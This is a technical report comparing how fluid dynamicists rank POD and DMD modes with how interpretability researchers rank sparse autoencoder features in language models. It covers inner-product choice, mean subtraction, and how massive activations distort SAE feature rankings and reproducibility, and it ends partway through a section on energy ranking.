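# Ranking modes in fluid dynamics and features in sparse autoencoders

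## Modes, features and why they have to be ranked

Modal decomposition techniques in fluid dynamics describe a complicated flow as a weighted sum of fixed spatial patterns, called modes. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a neural network's internal state as a weighted sum of fixed directions, and researchers then try to attach a meaning to each direction. A feature is one unit of an SAE together with its direction. In this report, "component" means either a mode or a feature.

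Either method can produce far more components than anyone can simulate or inspect, so the user has to rank them and keep a few. John Lumley introduced modal decomposition to turbulence research in 1967, and fluid dynamicists have since learned that the most energetic modes do not always drive the flow. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work, have faced a similar choice since about 2023, when they began training SAEs on language models.

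### The snapshot matrix

Both methods start from a table of recorded states. *Statistical Treatment, Fourier and Modal Decomposition* (Mendez, 2021) uses measurements of air flowing past a cylinder 5 mm across in a wind tunnel. An imaging system recorded the flow 3,000 times a second. Each record holds two velocity components at every point of a 71 × 30 grid, or 4,260 numbers. These numbers form a column called a snapshot, x. The 13,200 snapshots, placed side by side, form the snapshot matrix X, with n = 4,260 rows and m = 13,200 columns.

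A language model gives a table of the same shape. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, it has 4,096 entries. Recording it at one layer for every token in a large body of text gives a matrix of activations with 4,096 rows and one column per token.

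### Two ways to get modes

Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) is principal component analysis under another name. The user subtracts the average snapshot from every column and takes the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into three:

X = ΦΣΨᵀ

The columns φⱼ of Φ are the modes, which are orthogonal and have unit length. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σⱼ in decreasing order. Row j of ΣΨᵀ contains the amplitude aⱼ(t), which measures how strongly mode j is present in each snapshot and equals the inner product of the snapshot with φⱼ. The mode's energy is its mean squared amplitude, which equals λⱼ = σⱼ² divided by the number of snapshots. When the data are velocities, this corresponds to kinetic energy. For any r, the first r modes reconstruct the data with a smaller mean squared error than any other r directions could.

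How much of the fluctuation energy a few modes capture depends on the flow. Taira, Hemati and colleagues (2019), in *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, applied POD to 325 snapshots of a simulated cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of 100. (The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity; low values mean smooth flow.) Two modes captured 94.84% of the fluctuation energy and eight captured 99.97%. An earlier overview by Taira, Brunton and colleagues (2017), also titled *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows*, includes a turbulent flow over an airfoil at a Reynolds number of 23,000, where the first four modes captured about 19%.

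The order of the snapshots plays no part in POD: shuffle the columns of X, and the modes and energies come out the same. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) uses the order. It takes a second matrix X′ in which every column is the successor of the same column in X, and fits the linear map A that comes closest, in the least-squares sense, to turning one into the other:

X′ ≈ AX, with A = X′X⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. The eigenvectors of A are the DMD modes. Applying A to an eigenvector only multiplies it by a number μ, so the pattern keeps its shape from one snapshot to the next while its size changes by the factor |μ| and its phase turns by the angle of μ. With a time δt between snapshots, the growth rate is log|μ|/δt and the frequency is that angle divided by 2πδt. In the wind-tunnel data the cylinder at first sheds vortices at about 459 Hz, so the eigenvalue of the matching mode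 should lie at an angle of roughly 55 degrees.

For a flow with 100,000 numbers per snapshot, A would have ten billion entries. Practitioners therefore restrict the problem to the leading r POD modes and find the eigenvectors of an r × r matrix. For a strictly periodic flow such as the cylinder wake, DMD returns the same patterns as POD, with each pair of POD modes appearing as the real and imaginary parts of one DMD mode. In general the two sets differ. Each DMD mode has exactly one frequency and one growth rate, while a POD mode's amplitude can mix many frequencies, but DMD modes need not be orthogonal.

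### The sparse autoencoder

SAEs learn more directions than the activation has dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network may store more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping, non-orthogonal directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives superposition as a suspected reason why single neurons respond to unrelated contexts.

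An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, with n entries, into a code z with M entries, where M is much larger than n and nearly all entries of z are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry zⱼ by a decoder direction dⱼ and adds up the results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the older form as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

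x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, the b terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss has two terms, the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations in the code. A larger β makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Because the penalty falls whenever an activation gets smaller, it also biases every active feature towards zero.

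Gao and colleagues instead use the TopK form, in which the encoder keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)). The loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the user sets the number of active features directly by choosing k. Another variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses it for SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models.

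*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained TopK SAEs with about 64,000 features on Qwen3-8B, with k set to 50 or 100. The SAEs turn each vector of 4,096 numbers into a list of 50 or 100 features and their strengths.

### What people do with the components

Fluid dynamicists often want a reduced-order model, a small set of equations for the amplitudes of a few modes that reproduces the behaviour of the full flow. The standard way to get one is Galerkin projection. Write the velocity field as the mean flow plus the sum of aⱼ(t)φⱼ over the chosen modes. Substitute that sum into the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow, and take the inner product of the result with each mode in turn. Because the modes are orthogonal, each inner product isolates the rate of change of a single amplitude:

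daᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼaⱼ + Σⱼₖ Gᵢⱼₖaⱼaₖ

The numbers F and G depend only on the mode shapes and the viscosity, so they need to be computed only once. A computer can then step a few ordinary differential equations forward in time instead of simulating the whole grid. Whether this works depends on the choice of modes. Taira and colleagues report that the oscillations in Deane and colleagues' four-mode model of the cylinder wake grew slowly without bound, and that a six-mode model did better.

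Interpretability researchers more often intervene on one feature at a time. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to its mean, and measures how the model's output changes. Zeroing feature j subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the model's activation h and leaves the rest of h unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the decoder direction, so that h becomes h + αdⱼ. Attribution is a first-order estimate of the effect of such an edit. For an edit Δ and an output F, it is the inner product of Δ with the gradient of F, averaged over prompts. These definitions follow *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026).

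### Why there is no way around ranking

A simulated cylinder flow takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 numbers per snapshot, and the computation a Galerkin model needs grows with about the cube of the number of modes, so the model has to keep only some of them. Testing every possible selection is impractical, because a hundred candidate modes allow about 186 billion different sets of eight.

SAE dictionaries are bigger. The widths in *Gemma Scope 2* run from about 16,000 features to one million, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million on GPT-4. Some features never activate; Gao and colleagues cite an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million ever did. But researchers usually want to study more than one layer, which multiplies the number of features. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate SAE for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, which makes more than two million features for one fairly small model.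 Even when sparsity limits each token to 50 active features per layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1.8 million activations across the 36 layers.

POD at least delivers its modes in an order. DMD does not, and Taira and colleagues list this in their 2017 overview among its weaknesses: deciding which modes matter physically is difficult, or at least subjective. The numbering of SAE features is usually arbitrary as well. Swap two rows of the encoder, with their offsets, and the matching columns of the decoder, and the reconstruction stays the same. (Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that the early features must do a passable job alone, are a partial exception.)

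So the user has to choose a criterion, and the right one depends on the use. For flows, "most important" may refer to energy, a band of frequencies or one region of space, as Mendez (2020) points out in *Generalized and Multiscale Modal Analysis*. For SAEs, Guo and colleagues point to a mismatch between how researchers find features and how they use them. Researchers usually look for features whose activations correlate with some behaviour, then intervene on those features.

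Limited compute is another reason to use scores that are quick to calculate. Ablating features one by one takes a separate run of the model for each feature on each prompt. A single backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, and multiplication then gives the attribution of every feature at a given layer.

### How the two vocabularies line up

| Flow | Network | How far the match goes |
|---|---|---|
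| Snapshot: the flow field at one instant | Activation vector at one token | Both are columns of a data matrix, and the same linear algebra applies |
| Mode φⱼ | Decoder direction dⱼ | Both are fixed vectors in a weighted sum; the rules for finding them differ |
| Amplitude aⱼ(t) | Feature activation zⱼ(x) | Both are the weights in that sum; a POD amplitude is linear in the snapshot, an SAE activation is not |
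| Adjoint solution | Backpropagated gradient | Mathematically the same for the discrete equations |

The adjoint in the last row is a companion set of equations that works backward to compute how sensitive an output is to earlier states. If a linear flow model advances its state with a matrix A, the adjoint model uses the transpose Aᵀ. Backpropagation similarly multiplies the gradient at each layer by the transpose of that layer's matrix of derivatives. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives backpropagation through a feedforward network from the adjoint method, and *A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022) equates the two. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) describes adjoint methods as extremely popular in fluid dynamics, for instance in shaping vehicles and aircraft.

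The other rows are inferred from the definitions, with some support from Mendez's 2020 chapter. Mendez observes that projecting a signal onto a basis and back is, in machine-learning terms, an autoencoder. The projection encodes the signal as a few coefficients, and the weighted sum decodes them. POD is then a linear autoencoder with fewer units than dimensions. An SAE has more units than dimensions and a nonlinear code, and these two differences cause most of the problems with the comparison.

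### Where the correspondence breaks

POD returns at most as many modes as the snapshot has entries, and because the modes are orthogonal, their energies add up to the total. An SAE's 64,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions cannot all be orthogonal. Suppose two unit directions have an inner product of 0.6 and both features are active at strength 1. Their sum has a squared length of 3.2. The two features contribute 1 each, and the remaining 1.2 comes from their overlap. There is no unique way to divide that 1.2 between them, so "the share of variance due to feature j" has no unique value. DMD modes raise the same difficulty, so the difference is partly between POD and the other two methods, rather than between fluid dynamics and SAEs.

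An overcomplete set of directions, with more basis vectors than dimensions, also leaves the weights undetermined. Mendez notes that infinitely many combinations reproduce the same signal, and that the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. That choice generally spreads the signal over many directions, whereas SAE training favours combinations with few active features. The weights therefore depend on the method as well as the data.

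The SAE's code is also nonlinear. A POD amplitude is an inner product, so the amplitudes of a sum of two snapshots are the sums of their amplitudes. This fails for a TopK encoder with k = 1, two features and no offsets. If one input has scores of (3, 2) and another has (0, 2), their codes are (3, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to (3, 2). But the sum of the inputs has scores of (3, 4), and its code is (0, 4) because the encoder keeps only the highest score. Truncated POD also uses the same r modes for every snapshot, whereas an SAE selects a new subset of features for every token. The number of components an SAE needs therefore depends on whether it is counted for one token (50) or for a body of text (perhaps tens of thousands).

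The other difficulty is that successive layers of a network have different weights, whereas a flow under steady conditions obeys the same law at every instant. A DMD eigenvalue μ is meaningful for such a flow because the same factor applies again at each time step. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) applied DMD to transformers, the usual architecture of language models, but they had to fit a new linear map for each layer. They read the size of an eigenvalue as a local tendency of that layer to expand or contract. The eigenvalues were useful for predicting before training whether a run would diverge, but they do not describe a pattern that grows or oscillates through the network.

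*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) points out that the SAE loss involves only the activations of one layer, not the maps before or after it. A feature at layer 10 need not have any successor at layer 11, so it has no growth rate or frequency. Treating token position as time does not solve this. The same weights apply at every position, but each position also brings a new outside input, the next token, and the SAE loss has no term that links one token to another.

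Dhor and Chen's own work qualifies this. They treat depth as time and the contributions from other tokens as an external input, and fit a Koopman model, which tracks functions of the state that evolve linearly even where the state itself does not. Their definition uses the same map at every depth, which is an idealisation, since a transformer's layers differ. On Qwen3-8B the estimated eigenvalues converged with more data at the rate their theory predicts, so a transformer may well have a spectrum of its own. But in a test on how a model identifies which person in a sentence receives something, the corresponding modes predicted the effects of ablation better than random directions did and worse than ordinary principal components.

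## Choosing the measure of size before decomposing

POD ranks modes by energy, which is a squared length, so the ranking depends on how the user defines length. Suppose a probe in an air stream records velocity and temperature, which fluctuate independently with standard deviations of 2 metres per second and 1 kelvin. The variances are 4 and 1, so the velocity mode comes first with 80% of the total. If the user records the same velocity fluctuations in kilometres per second, their variance becomes 0.000004 and the temperature mode has nearly all of the total.

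Every ranking by variance depends on how the user weights each variable, where they put the origin, and how they scale each snapshot or direction before the decomposition. For SAEs, the wrong choice can fill the top of a ranking with features that a second training run would not find.

### Inner products for flows

A general inner product has the form ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀQy, where Q is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product has Q equal to the identity. POD under Q is equivalent to ordinary POD of the rescaled snapshots Q^½x, so changing Q can change the modes, their energies and their order. According to Mendez, variants of POD differ in two places, the inner product and the averaging procedure. The choice of inner product matters even for a single variable. On a grid with many small cells near a wall, the plain dot product overweights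 the wall region, and the usual remedy is to weight each point by the volume of its cell.

In an incompressible flow, kinetic energy is a natural choice because the velocity components share a unit. In a compressible flow, thermodynamic variables such as density and temperature also drive the motion, and Rowley, Colonius and Murray (2004), in *Model reduction for compressible flows using POD and Galerkin projection*, argue that the snapshots must include both kinds of variable. Total energy looks like the obvious measure, but it does not define a norm. Gomez, in a Stanford research brief, gives the reason: total energy is quadratic in the velocity u but linear in the internal energy e. Doubling a fluctuation has to quadruple its squared norm, and it only doubles the internal-energy term, which can also be negative. Chu proposed a quadratic measure in 1965:

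E = ∫ [ρ̄ u′·u′/2 + (γ − 1) ē ρ′²/(2ρ̄) + ρ̄ e′²/(2ē)] dx

Here ρ is the density, γ is the ratio of specific heats, primes mark fluctuations and bars mark time averages. All three terms are energies per unit volume, so a change of units cannot reorder the modes.

Rowley, Colonius and Murray introduce an energy-based inner product and combine it with an approximation of the Navier–Stokes equations that holds for cold flows at moderate Mach number (the ratio of the flow speed to the speed of sound). Galerkin projection then gives equations that are quadratic in the amplitudes, as in the incompressible case, and much simpler than those obtained by projecting the full compressible equations.

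The inner product also affects whether the reduced-order model is stable. Suppose the full system is dx/dt = f(x) and its energy xᵀQx never grows. Galerkin projection replaces f with Pf, where P projects onto the chosen modes. If the projection is orthogonal under the same Q, then xᵀQPf = xᵀQf for any state x built from those modes. At any such state, the reduced model's energy therefore changes at the same rate as the full system's, so it cannot grow either. Under another inner product the equality generally fails, and the reduced model of a stable flow can blow up. *Stable Galerkin reduced order models for linearized compressible flow* (2009) shows this dependence for compressible flow and derives a suitable inner product for the linearised Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

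*On the choice of norm for modeling compressible flow dynamics* (2002) compares norms on simulations of two flows, a turbulent jet at Mach 0.9 and the flow over an open cavity. Different norms gave different "energetic structures" in both. For the cavity, modes that combined all the flow variables in one vector led to more accurate and more stable models than separate modes for each variable. For the jet, a few modes represented the motion near the nozzle fairly well, but norms based on volume integrals of pressure and velocity did not capture the radiated sound. Sound carries a tiny share of a jet's energy, so an engineer who wants a quieter jet needs some other measure. (Balanced truncation, which ranks directions by their response to inputs and their effect on outputs, does not depend on the inner product chosen for the state.)

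### Subtracting the mean

Chen, Tu and Rowley (2012), in *Variants of dynamic mode decomposition*, note that reduced-order models typically need the mean subtracted to satisfy the boundary conditions. If air enters the domain at 10 metres per second in every snapshot, a mode built from the raw snapshots will generally have some velocity at the inlet, so changing its amplitude will change the inflow. Subtracting the mean makes the inlet velocity zero in every snapshot, and therefore in every mode.

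In DMD, however, the same step can erase the dynamics. Take N snapshots and subtract their mean, so that the centred snapshots sum to zero. If the first N − 1 of them are linearly independent, DMD can fit every step exactly. Along each eigenvector the amplitude is then multiplied by μ at every step, and the zero sum requires

1 + μ + μ² + … + μᴺ⁻¹ = 0

The solutions are the Nth roots of 1, apart from 1 itself. They depend only on the number of snapshots. Every growth rate is zero and every frequency is a multiple of 1/(Nδt), so the result is a discrete Fourier transform. With 100 snapshots from the wind-tunnel recording, taken at 3,000 a second, the only possible frequencies would be multiples of 30 Hz. The vortex shedding at 459 Hz would appear as a mixture of 450 Hz, 480 Hz and other multiples.

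*Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Hirsh, Harris and colleagues, 2019) defends centring. It proves that, for any data, subtracting the means of X and X′ separately is equivalent to fitting X′ ≈ AX + b, with a constant vector b added to every column. This is the same as including an intercept in a regression.

Their answer to the Fourier result is that the centred snapshots are linearly dependent when a linear system has a fixed point and the record is long enough, so the argument above does not apply. But measurement noise makes almost any set of snapshots linearly independent if there are fewer snapshots than numbers in each snapshot. The user then has to estimate the rank the data would have without noise and truncate the singular value decomposition at that rank. An older version of DMD, which writes the last snapshot as a combination of all the earlier ones, has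 no such truncation and returns one eigenvalue per snapshot.

Hirsh and colleagues show that centring data from a purely linear system changes at most one eigenvalue. If the data contain a steady background pattern, its eigenvalue changes from 1 to 0. For a system with a constant term b, DMD with centring always recovers the right modes if the record is long enough, whereas DMD without it often fails, especially when A has full rank. After trials on the Lorenz equations, a surveillance video and brain recordings, they recommend centring as a standard first step. *Mean Subtraction and Mode Selection in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) calls centring a point of contention in the older version of DMD, and proves a condition under which the equivalence with the Fourier transform cannot hold. Centring is therefore reasonable when the snapshots clearly outnumber the modes and the user truncates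 the noise, but risky for a short record without truncation.

SAEs already have an intercept, such as the offset b_pre in the TopK form, which shifts the origin. Many users also subtract the mean activation before training. Centring has caused little trouble. The larger problem is a direction that still holds most of the variance after the mean is subtracted.

### One direction with most of the variance

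Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first. These values mostly don't depend on the text. Early layers write them into the residual stream, where they create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention in later layers.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how these values affect SAEs in ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. They took middle-layer activations on 5 million tokens of WikiText-103 and subtracted the mean. The first principal component (PC1), called the first POD mode in fluid dynamics, still accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and four times as many features as activation dimensions,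 usually with five random seeds per model.

The usual score for an SAE is variance explained, or its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Let w be the share of variance along PC1. Errors along PC1 and errors outside it are orthogonal, so their squares add:

FVU_total = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_outside

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

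FVU_outside ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, FVU_total is 0.443% and w is 96.85%, so the SAE leaves 0.443/3.15, or 14.1%, of the remaining variance unexplained, the same as the direct measurement. In the table below, a feature counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction from another run. The "top 50" are the features whose removal harms the model's predictions most.

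| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Shared: all features | Shared: top 50 | Shared: top 50 after removing PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
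| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The total score is a misleading guide to which SAEs are good. Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest error in the third column but the highest in the fourth, where the total understates the error by a factor of about 890.

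### Why the top features do not come back

In GPT-2, the most important features were harder to find again than random ones, although one would expect the opposite because both the model and the data should constrain them. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. In four other models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match. Llama-3.1-8B and 70B showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

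The inversion affects only the top of the ranking, which is the part researchers generally study. In GPT-2 the shared fraction rises from 5.5% of the top 50 to 60% of the top 300, and across whole dictionaries importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation.

Delisle and Tan trace the inversion to the many ways in which a TopK SAE can rebuild a single direction. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u any unit vector perpendicular to it. Take two features with the decoder directions

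d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If θ is 60 degrees and both features have activation a, their contributions along u cancel and the sum is a·v. A second training run can use another perpendicular vector u′ and do equally well. Each direction in the first pair has a cosine of only 0.25 with each direction in the second, so neither feature has a match in the other run. TopK training limits the number of active features but does not penalize their size, so it does not favor one pair over the other.

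The same arithmetic explains why these features look important. With both features present, the squared error is zero. Removing both leaves a squared error of a², all of it along PC1. Removing only one also leaves a², but three quarters of it lies along u, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's contribution in that direction. At 80 degrees, removing one feature causes about eight times as much squared error as removing both.

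The trained SAEs fit this account. Delisle and Tan grouped features by the squared cosine between their decoder direction and PC1. Features below about 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for their dictionary. Features in an intermediate range, called tiles, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two features closely aligned with PC1, and these recurred in every run.

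They also split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing only the outside part left PC1 intact but caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. The result changed for Qwen-2.5-7B when they removed all 50 features together. Removing the whole features raised the next-token loss by 5.65 nats (natural-log units), removing only the parts along PC1 raised it by 4.43, and removing only the parts outside PC1 raised it by 1.98. So the model does depend on PC1, but a feature's individual score mostly measures the effect of breaking a cancellation when that feature is removed.

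The effect is weaker under a gentler test than setting a feature to zero. When Delisle and Tan replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Two gradient-based scores did not help, with between 7% and 12.5% of GPT-2's top 50 recurring under them.

### Penalising large activations or removing the component

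If the problem is that the TopK loss doesn't penalize activation size, adding a penalty should help. Delisle and Tan added β‖z‖₁ to the loss. In the 60-degree example, the pair of tiles has a total activation of 2a, whereas one feature along PC1 would need only a. With β = 0.3 on GPT-2, the shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%.

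The penalty did not replace the tiles with one clean feature, however. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now found mostly the same ones. SAEs with the older ReLU and L1 loss, which has this penalty built in, shared 95–100% of their top 50 in all eight models tested. The L1 penalty's bias towards small activations is usually a fault, but it is useful here.

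The penalty strength, β, needs to be chosen carefully. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 10 left about 8 active features per token and more than half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, which also limited the size of the training gradients, even β = 0.3 left almost no features active.

The second remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, changes the data instead. It subtracts the part of each activation along PC1, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. The last column of the table shows the effect on the top 50. The error outside PC1 fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in every other model. Some of the improvement comes from freed capacity, because on tokens with massive activations a standard SAE in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B uses about 63 of its 64 active features for directions partly aligned with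 PC1. Bypass also stores one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan tested it with k reduced to 63 to compensate. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99% of the improvement, and three other models kept 68–80%.

Someone who has already trained an SAE can keep it unchanged and remove from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the features in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. The features on the new list have smaller effects. In GPT-2, the mean damage per feature falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, which suggests that most of the old figure came from tiling.

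The corrected rankings also work better for some interventions. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and edited them to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of the sentence changed. Edits to features from the standard ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the aligned features raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4%, and bypass gave similar figures. Neither helped in Pythia-160M. Automated descriptions of the top features became more accurate in five of eight models, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy of classifiers trained on 20 selected features changed by no more than one percentage point. The correction mainly changes which features reach the top, and the share of features that recur, measured over whole dictionaries, stayed between 44% and 68%.

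### Where the inversion is absent

The two Gemma models are the clearest exceptions. Their top 50 features recur more often than the rest of the dictionary under standard TopK training. Both models also have the lowest shares of variance along PC1, which fits the explanation. Pythia-70M has the next lowest share and shows no inversion either. On the verb task, 64–65% of the edits to Gemma-2-2B succeeded with or without a correction. Gemma-2-9B was tested only on a second version of the task, where bypass raised its success rate from 56% to 64%.

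PC1's share alone does not determine how strong the inversion is. Llama-3.1-8B has about the same share as GPT-2 but a much milder inversion, because its tiles are active almost only at the special token that starts each text. Leaving out the first position cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The choice of tokens for the snapshot matrix therefore also affects the ranking, and its effect varies by model.

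The need to remove PC1 also depends on the layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 has only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without any correction. In the image model DINOv2, the accuracy score has the same flaw, since the autoencoder leaves 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside PC1. Removing PC1 barely reduced the 34%, and the share of all features that recur fell from 29% to 17%, so the remedy may not carry over to image models.

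### Scaling and whitening

Some developers rescale each activation before training, which reduces the weight of tokens with massive values. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 do this. Delisle and Tan found that, for the same dictionary, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total when measured on the original activations and 1.03 times the total on the rescaled ones. Qwen-Scope's developers instead left extreme activations out of training. On unfiltered text, the median error outside PC1 was 98.8 times the total. Removing about 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. Rescaling does not always help. When Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on normalised activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 rose from 32% to 47%.

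Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. If the covariance matrix of the activations is EDEᵀ, with principal directions in E and variances in D, the whitened activation is

y = D^(−½) Eᵀ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. In terms of inner products, this replaces the identity with the inverse of the covariance matrix. POD of whitened data would be pointless, because every direction has a variance of 1 and none comes first. An SAE can still learn from such data, since it looks for sparse combinations and can use structure that the covariance does not contain.

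Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs to encode and decode whitened activations, and computed the reconstruction error after converting the output back to the original coordinates. They scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. One test uses a single feature to classify texts. Another measures how well ablating the features tied to a confounding variable, such as gender in a classifier of professions, removes the false correlation. A third checks whether ablating the features of one class leaves the other classes unaffected.

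| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Classification with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of false correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective effect on one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

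Whitening made single features better classifiers in both kinds of SAE and reduced the variance explained by about 5%. The small changes in the last two rows for TopK are not statistically significant. The ReLU SAEs improved greatly on those tests (by 372% in the last row), but they started low and still scored below TopK SAEs without whitening. One likely reason for the difference is that whitening also changes the L1 penalty, which these ReLU SAEs compute on the whitened code and TopK SAEs don't have. Sarawatula and Klindt also note that if all directions count equally, the SAE may use features for directions that contain only noise.

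Delisle and Tan compared whitening with bypass on Qwen-2.5-7B, using 64 numbers per token for both. Whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39.4% and bypass lowered it by 37.6%. Whitening also made the total error 2.4 times larger, yet the language model predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstruction in place than with the standard SAE's (a loss of 2.465 against 2.505). Ranking these two SAEs by total error therefore puts them in the wrong order. On GPT-2, whitening made predictions slightly worse, and on Gemma-2-2B it did not reduce the error outside PC1. The case for whitening is strongest where one direction dominates.

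### Is the first principal component a mean flow?

Removing PC1 looks like subtracting a mean flow. Both methods take out a large, simple part of the data, decompose the rest and add the large part back afterwards. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 points nearly along the mean activation, up to sign, with an absolute cosine of 0.949. Neither part is safe to discard, because the mean flow affects how fluctuations grow in a Galerkin model and the language model's attention sinks depend on PC1. The comparison is an inference from the algebra, but one of Delisle and Tan's experiments tests it.

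A mean flow is one fixed vector, while the coefficient of PC1 varies from token to token. Delisle and Tan first replaced that coefficient with its overall average, which treats PC1 as part of the mean. The next-token loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used a separate average for each position in the text, which brought GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma models to within 0.01 of their original loss. In those four models, PC1 acts as a background that depends on position and hardly at all on the words.

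With the position averages, the loss in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 4.44, and in Pythia-6.9B the averages undid only about a quarter of the damage. The comparison with a mean flow fails for these two models because the coefficient depends on more than position, and the models use the variation that position doesn't explain. Anyone who removes PC1 from the activations has to keep its value for every token and count it as a component alongside the SAE's features.

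## Ranking by energy or by activity

Once the user has fixed the inner product and the origin, the simplest way to rank POD modes is by energy, from the largest λⱼ down. The usual counterpart for SAEs is to rank features by how often they fire (have an activation above zero) or how strongly. Both rankings are good guides to what is in the recorded data, but much less reliable guides to what drives the system.

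### What energy ranking guarantees

POD's guarantee, that the first r modes give the smallest mean squared error of any r directions, comes from the Eckart–Young theorem. That error equals the sum of the discarded energies, λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …

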